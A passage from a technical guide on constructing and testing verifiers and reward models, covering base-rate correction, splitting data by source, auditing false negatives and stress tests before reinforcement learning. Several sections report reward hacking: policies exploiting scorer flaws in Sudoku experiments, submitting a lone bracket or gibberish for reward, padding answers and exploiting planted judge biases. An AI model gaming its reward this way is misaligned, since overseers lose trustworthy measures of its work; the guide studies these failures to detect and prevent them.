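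*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) trains a reward model on pairs of increasing difficulty, but finds that a language model labels difficult pairs less accurately. A strict easy-to-hard order may therefore put the least accurate labels at the end of training.

In the running example, the team could first train the verifier on the classification tasks, mismatched pairs and damaged answers, along with their right answers. It would finish with the 8,000 answers written by the policy, which are closest to what the verifier will score, and mix in some earlier examples to prevent forgetting. Both stages have a base rate of 25%, so switching between them doesn't shift the scores.

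### Correcting the scores for a different base rate

The finished set has a base rate of 25%, but the policy may be right 60% of the time in use. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right are the odds before reading it, multiplied by how much more common such an answer is among right answers than among wrong ones. If only the base rate changes, the team can correct each score before applying $\sigma$:

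$$z_{\text{use}} = z + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}}{1-\pi_{\text{use}}} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the base rate in training and $\pi_{\text{use}}$ is the base rate in use. If these are 25% and 60%, the shift is $0.405 - (-1.099) \approx 1.50$.

| Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 |
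| 0.90 | 0.98 |

A verifier that has learned nothing gives every answer 0.25, which the correction correctly changes to 0.60. If the team weighted each wrong answer by 1/3, the effective $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is 50% and the shift is only 0.41.

The correction matters when the team uses a threshold, but not for best-of-N selection. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that, with two classes, such a correction is equivalent to moving the threshold. Here, accepting corrected scores above 0.5 is the same as accepting original scores above 0.18.

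The correction is valid only if the right answers seen in use resemble the right answers in training, and the wrong answers resemble the wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls this situation prior shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common but shows itself in the same way.

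A constructed set rarely meets this condition. A third of its wrong answers to open-ended tasks are mismatched, but a policy rarely gives an answer that far off topic, such as a recipe in reply to a dinner invitation. Suppose a verifier can detect only whether an answer is on topic. In training, a third of on-topic answers are right, so the verifier scores each of them 0.33. If all of the policy's answers are on topic and 60% are right, the score should be 0.60, but the correction raises it to 0.69.

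The correction can also fail for other reasons:

- Scores from a pairwise or grouped loss have no fixed zero point. The centering term used by Fan and colleagues keeps scores near zero but doesn't make zero mean a 50% chance of being right.
- The policy may be right on 90% of classification tasks and 40% of open-ended ones. The overall base rate is then 60%, but each type needs its own shift.
- The verifier may be overconfident. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by dividing $z$ by a constant chosen on validation data, which the team should do before applying the shift.

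The base rate in use may also be unknown. *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* (2023) estimates it from how often a classifier chooses each class. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and accepts 62% of the policy's answers. The base rate is then $(0.62-0.20)/(0.90-0.20) = 60\%$. This estimate depends on the same condition as the correction. If that condition is doubtful, it is safer to label a few hundred of the policy's answers by hand and fit the shift to them directly.

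The same verifier's precision (the share of approved answers that are correct) drops from 87% to 60% when the base rate of correct answers drops from 60% to 25%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that differences in precision between verifiers can therefore come partly from the policies that produced the answers.

### Splitting by source item

The team should divide the 10,000 original pairs into training, validation and test sets before it makes any wrong answers, and keep everything made from a pair in the same set as that pair. If the team instead made all 40,000 examples first and put a random 10% in the test set, 99.9% of the right answers in the test set would have at least one wrong answer to the same task in the training set. A verifier that had memorised the Friday email could then reject the Thursday version because the two differ, without checking the instruction.

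Mismatched pairs combine two source items, so the team should shuffle answers only within each set. Otherwise, training answers will turn up in the test set. Nearly identical tasks, such as two requests to decline dinner on Friday, also belong in the same set.

Lee and colleagues split their robot videos by the original task description, so all videos with the same description are in the same set. A rewritten instruction could still match an original description in another set, so it is worth searching for duplicates again after constructing the negatives.

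### Auditing each source for false negatives

Finally, the team should draw a random sample of the examples labelled wrong from each source and have people check whether they really are wrong. If the checkers find no false negatives among $n$ examples, the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Upper limit on the false-negative rate | Checks needed if none is found |
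|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

With 300 checks, finding one false negative raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and finding ten raises it to about 5.6%.

A single sample of 300 from the whole set isn't enough. Even if it contains no false negatives, there could still be about 300 among the 30,000 answers labeled wrong. If those were all damaged emails, 5% of that source would be mislabeled. Checking 300 examples from each of the four sources takes 1,200 checks, or 20 hours at a minute each.

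The checkers shouldn't see the intended label, and the sample should include some right answers so that they can't guess the label. When Lee and colleagues had people check their test set, the screen showed the proposed grade and a language model's reasons for accepting it, which may have made the checkers more likely to agree. A similar audit of the answers labelled right would catch mistakes in the original data.

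Suppose the verifier can recognise every good email, and 1% of the mismatched answers and 10% of both the damaged and the sampled ones are actually good. Then there are 0.21 good answers labelled wrong for every one labelled right, so a good email scores $1/1.21 = 0.83$ instead of 1. If the rate is 1% in all three sources, it scores 0.97.

If a source fails the audit, the team can fix the procedure that produced it, or filter the examples and audit them again. *AceMath* (2024), a report on models for mathematics, describes one such filter. To build the training set, the developers collected answers from 14 language models and used a program to compare them with reference answers. The program sometimes rejected correct answers written in an unusual format, so the developers ranked the rejected answers with an existing reward model and sampled negatives from the 14 lowest-scoring ones for each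 problem. They report that this worked better than choosing negatives at random. This filter, too, removes convincing wrong answers, so a team that uses it should keep some high-scoring negatives that a person has confirmed are wrong.

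## Testing the scorer before anything is trained against it

A verifier can achieve almost perfect accuracy on held-out examples from its own dataset and still ruin a policy trained against it. The held-out examples contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training set, in the same proportions, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including outputs that never appeared in the dataset.

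### Three Sudoku experiments

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) showed this with small networks on Sudoku completion, a task that a program can check exactly. A valid Sudoku is a 9-by-9 grid of digits with no repeated digit in any row, column or 3-by-3 block. The policy sees the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and writes the rest. A scorer estimates the probability that the finished grid is valid, and that probability is the reward. The scorer's training set had a different defect in each of the three experiments.

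**Nearly all the negatives share a flaw.** This set had 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 randomly sampled invalid ones. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, a digit repeated in the bottom row (the last nine numbers). Chance would produce about this share, because nine random digits are all different only $9!/9^9 \approx 0.09\%$ of the time. The scorer could therefore do very well by checking a single row, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out grids. The table shows what the policy wrote in its first 1,500 training steps.

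| Policy's output | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine numbers | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, with a repeat | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Of the outputs that avoided the flaw, 92.8% were still invalid. The reward for a valid grid was only 0.016 higher than for one of these invalid grids, so it gave the policy little training signal for getting the rest of the grid right. Training a scorer on mismatched pairs carries the same risk.

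**A few wrong labels can mislead a scorer if they share a feature.** In one training set of 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid, 500 of the grids labelled valid were invalid, or 0.05% of the whole set. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The scorer was 99.3% accurate on held-out data but approved all 1,000 invalid grids in a fresh sample ending in 7. During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, while fewer than 15% were valid. A policy that imitated the same 500,000 positives, including the errors, got 74.7% right.

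The result follows from the formula for the best possible score, $p_+/(p_+ + k\,p_-)$. No negative ended in 7, so for grids that did, $p_-$ was zero and the best score was 1. An audit of 300 random positives would probably have missed the problem, because it had only a 26% chance of including any of the 500 errors.

**The policy produces outputs that the data never covered.** All 400,000 grids in this set ended in 1. The scorer was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids. It wrongly approved only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. The reward again rose above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the policy's grids were valid.

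The same thing happened with text. The shortest summary in one scorer's training data had seven tokens, and a policy trained against that scorer learned to write one- or two-token summaries more than 90% of the time.

Pang and colleagues designed the Sudoku sets to fail, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, not how common they are. *Checking the Checkers* supports the general point with more recent experiments on language models, in which a checker for arithmetic answers wrongly rewarded those with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the checker made the mistake only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The survey concludes that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and repeat it.

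### Six tests in order of cost

| Test | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input test | One small classifier | The answer alone predicts the label |
| Accuracy by source | A breakdown of existing results | One kind of wrong answer often passes |
| Leaving one source out | One training run per source | Wrong answers from the missing source pass |
| Real failures | A few hundred human labels | Accuracy is far lower than on constructed negatives |
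| Best-of-N as N grows | Many samples, several hundred labels | True success falls while the score rises |
| Short reinforcement-learning run | A training run, with people reading outputs | Reward rises and quality doesn't |

Before training the verifier, the team can run a **partial-input test**, in which a small classifier predicts each label from the answer alone. If 25% of the answers are correct, always predicting 25% gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.562, so a clearly lower loss on held-out answers means that something in the answers predicts the label. Some of these clues are not shortcuts, since "2 × 3 = 8" is wrong whatever the question. But one model picks the right option for 41% of MMLU-Pro questions without reading them, so the team should check its own set for similar clues.

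This test measures an average, so it misses rare clues. In the Sudoku set with 500 wrong labels, knowing the last digit would barely change the loss. The team should also list words and patterns that nearly always come with the same label, however rare they are. Pang and colleagues give two examples from a translation dataset in which experts had marked errors. The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses unmarked, and after reinforcement learning more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained an ellipsis. In another run the policy overused "conduct", which makes up only 0.01% of the dataset's tokens, and wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

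**Accuracy by source** requires only a record of how the team made each test example. The table shows invented results for a test set of 4,000 examples in the same proportions as the full set.

| Test examples | Number | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,000 | 95% |
| Wrong options | 1,200 | 99% |
| Mismatched pairs | 600 | 100% |
| Damaged answers | 600 | 97% |
| Policy's failures | 600 | 60% |
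| All | 4,000 | 92% |

The overall figure looks good, but the verifier approves 40% of the policy's failures, which are the wrong answers it will be given in use. Results on right answers should be broken down the same way. If the verifier accepts 99% of the human emails and 80% of the policy's good ones, it is probably judging style. Error can vary just as much between parts of a real benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model has an average error of 0.665 grades, but its error on individual robot datasets ranges from 0.10 to 1.39.

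A group of nonsense answers is also worth adding. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on 471 maths problems with 13 kinds of nonsense answer, including a lone bracket, gibberish and a sentence asserting that the answer is correct. The verifiers were given the reference answer, so these should have been easy to reject. One verifier that they had fine-tuned for the job still accepted 29.5% of the near-empty answers and 35.0% of those that opened with an assertion or similar phrase.

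**Leaving one source of wrong answers out of training** simulates a kind of mistake that nobody anticipated. For example, the team can train the verifier without the damaged answers and then test it on them. It should also leave out the harmlessly edited right answers, because otherwise every edited answer in training would be right. Some loss of accuracy is normal, but if the verifier approves nearly all the damaged answers, it has learned to recognise the negatives it saw and little about correctness in general. A test of this kind, which needed no reinforcement learning, exposed the Sudoku scorer's 659 mistakes on grids with unfamiliar endings.

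**Real failures** come from the policy that the verifier will score. People label a random sample of the policy's outputs without seeing the verifier's scores. If the verifier approves 20 of 100 failures, its false-approval rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. This test can contradict the easier ones. For example, RoboReward's constructed negatives greatly improved its results on its own benchmark but not on natural failures.

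The sample also goes out of date. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that works without reference answers. It caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The survey therefore recommends reporting both kinds of error on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

**Best-of-N selection** searches for answers that the verifier overrates. Suppose a policy is right 40% of the time and the verifier ranks its answers perfectly, except that one rare kind of wrong answer outscores everything else. If that kind makes up a share $q$ of the policy's answers, the chance that the top-ranked answer is right is

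$$(1-q)^N - (0.6-q)^N$$

The first term is the chance that none of the N answers is of the overrated kind, and the second removes the cases where all of them are ordinary wrong answers.

| N | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 84% |
| 16 | 98% | 85% |
| 64 | 94% | 53% |
| 256 | 77% | 8% |

At N = 4 the two verifiers look almost equally good, but at N = 256 the one that misjudges 1% of answers is much worse than a random pick. A team should therefore plot true success against N well beyond the value it plans to use. It can sample 256 answers to each of 200 tasks once and draw the smaller groups from those samples. People then have to judge only the top-ranked answer at each of the five group sizes, at most 1,000 answers in all. With the original GSM8K verifier, success declined beyond about 400 samples. Fan and colleagues tested their web-trained scorer only up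 to N = 32, so they could not have seen a decline that starts so late.

### The short reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning selects for overrated answers more strongly than best-of-N does. Huang and colleagues checked for this during training, and their procedure can be copied. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training problems, had the policy answer them, and compared the verifier's average reward with that of a more trusted grader. This grader was GPT-4o with the reference answers, and it had agreed closely with people on 1,000 examples. For open-ended tasks such as the emails, people have to do the trusted grading, on smaller samples.

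The reward came from a program that compared answers with the reference and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reviewed the program's rejections. Fine-tuning the model for this task raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of right answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. After about 450 iterations, however, the reward from the fine-tuned version rose sharply while the trusted reward fell. The policy had learned to get reward by submitting a single character such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. Even the policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on maths benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when the verifier was the same model without fine-tuning.

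The verifier without fine-tuning also accepted many nonsense answers in the earlier test, yet no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to discover this flaw. If a training run shows no exploitation, the verifier can therefore be trusted only with policies about as strong as the one in that run.

A verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning worked better. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the trusted reward throughout training. A verifier that outputs a single number may share this advantage, since it writes no reasoning that an answer could steer. But it can still be gamed. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies have also gamed step verifiers used as the reward for whole answers.

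The necessary length of the run is hard to predict. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the gap between the measured and the true reward widens from the first steps. In another study that *Checking the Checkers* covers, policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases that the researchers had planted in a judge, and never exploited the other two. A 100-step run would thus catch some failures and miss others. Lowering $\beta$, the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, should expose problems sooner.

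At each checkpoint, people should read the highest-scoring outputs as well as a random sample. If the verifier's scores are probabilities, a random sample with an average score of 0.85 should contain about 85% good outputs. In the Sudoku experiment with 500 wrong labels, fewer than 15% of the outputs were good.

Automatic summaries can't replace this reading. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, word counts did not distinguish the runs that went wrong from the others. One policy that exploited its verifier had a higher F1 than the untrained model, 0.779 against 0.728. Its recall rose from 0.800 to 0.965 while its precision fell from 0.717 to 0.702, which fits a policy that pads its answers to cover everything.

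*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more sensitive measure. It is the share of requirements newly credited by the verifier since training began that a panel of stronger models rejects. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this share grew from 39% to 65% with a weak verifier on medical questions, while a strong verifier showed no such trend. The measure can reveal a problem while the average quality of the outputs is still improving.

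### States missing from the negatives

The same problem came up earlier in robotics. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) rewarded a robot arm using a classifier that predicted from camera images whether a task was done. When the classifier's negatives are fixed in advance, the policy can reach states unlike any of them, which the classifier may wrongly label as successes. In the researchers' view, a fixed set of negatives prevents this only if it covers every state the robot could reach.

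Their remedy was to ask a person about a few states during training. At regular intervals, the system picked the state with the highest success score since the last question, and the person said whether the task was done. They also tried asking about the states on which the classifier was least certain, the usual choice when labels are hard to get. This worked poorly because training pushes the policy toward failures that the classifier confidently scores as successes, and those are found among the high scores.

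They combined these questions with the adversarial approach, which treats everything the policy does as wrong. The table gives success rates over 10 trials per task, and each task started from 80 images of success.

| Classifier's training data | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus answers to questions | 60% | 100% | 0% |
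| All the policy's states as negatives | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The combined method used 25, 50 and 75 questions for the three tasks, fewer than one per 200 time steps. Only a "yes" answer changed the training data, because the policy's states already counted as negatives. The "yes" answers therefore added new positives and offset the false negatives that build up as a policy improves. With 10 trials per task, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the fixed classifier's complete failure on all three tasks is hard to explain by chance.

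Some current robot systems still use a fixed set of carefully chosen negatives. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a success classifier for each of four assembly tasks on about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images, then froze it. The negatives included near misses, such as a memory module only partly inserted or in the wrong slot. Their policies succeeded in at least 98% of the final trials, though an operator also corrected the robot during training. They credit the near misses with reducing false approvals but did not train a classifier without them for comparison. Likely mistakes are easier to cover in narrow tasks like these than in writing emails.

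### Returning failures to the training set

When a test finds wrong answers with high scores, the team can label them as wrong, add them to the training set and retrain the verifier. Recent methods search for such answers automatically.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for answers that a reward model scores above an ordinary good answer, but whose scores are very uncertain according to a measure computed from two reward models. Such answers are unlike the training data and probably bad. The method adds about 1,000 of them to the training set as the rejected answers in new preference pairs, then trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search stopped finding successful attacks, which is encouraging but shows only that this particular search no longer works.

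Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, search for good answers that the reward model scores low and bad answers that it scores high. To find the first kind, they start from a policy trained to write good answers. At each token, they take the policy's most probable choices and pick one that the reward model scores low, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To find the second kind, they use a policy trained on flipped preferences and pick tokens that the reward model scores high. They keep an answer only if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against its counterpart in the original pair, then add the pair to the training data in the correct order.

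They did this for only 5% of the training pairs, choosing those with the lowest loss because such pairs had been the most influential in earlier work. Retraining made the reward model more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings without hurting its accuracy on ordinary test pairs. It also didn't hurt the quality of answers chosen by best-of-N or written by policies trained with the new model.

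In both methods, the corrected label is an assumption. A policy trained to write bad answers sometimes writes a good one, which then enters the set as a false negative. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the answers the search finds. This would be a good use of a small labelling budget, since each label goes to a case the reward model probably gets wrong.

Retraining can also protect a policy during reinforcement learning, within limits. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that accepted empty or meaningless answers. Fine-tuning the judge on such answers, found by a search, cut average false approvals per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that these approvals had previously caused. A new search still found strings that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The team should therefore repeat the search after each repair and keep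 some of the failures it finds out of training to test whether the repair generalises.

### How well offline accuracy predicts usefulness

Offline accuracy is still useful. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues measured a reward model's error on held-out simulated episodes before training and at several checkpoints during it. They then used each version to train policies on the three Robomimic tasks they had used to compare types of reward. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' final performance. If the relationship is linear, accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in final performance.

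The comparison mostly covers one model at different stages of training, so it is less useful for choosing between reward models that make different kinds of mistakes. It also used the simulator's labels, not constructed ones.

The real-robot trial compared reward models from different developers. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task. The average error is measured in grades on RoboReward's benchmark. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics.

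| Source of the reward | Average error | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| A person | – | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model produced the better policy on both tasks, and human judgment produced a better one still. But the experiment covered only two reward models, two tasks and one type of robot arm, with no repeated training runs reported. With 20 trials, a 50% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70%, and a 75% rate has one of about 53% to 89%. The experiment is good evidence that RoboReward's scores can improve a policy, but much weaker evidence of how far they fall short of a person's.

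An average error also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. Both mistakes raise the average error, but only the first would reward a failure.

The results for robots and for maths verifiers may differ because the robot policy has less freedom in what it can produce. The reinforcement-learning method that Lee and colleagues used changes only the random noise fed into a pretrained controller, so the robot mostly makes movements that the controller could already produce, and held-out episodes are a fair sample of what the reward model will score. Huang and colleagues' policy could write any string of characters, and it produced strings unlike anything in the verifier's test set.

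*Checking the Checkers* finds that accuracy only roughly predicts the outcome of training. In one study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than before training, while judges at 92% or more improved it. Smaller differences can mislead, since one judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but still trained better policies. A team can reasonably use offline accuracy to discard weak verifiers, then choose among the rest by their results on real failures, in best-of-N selection and in the short training run.
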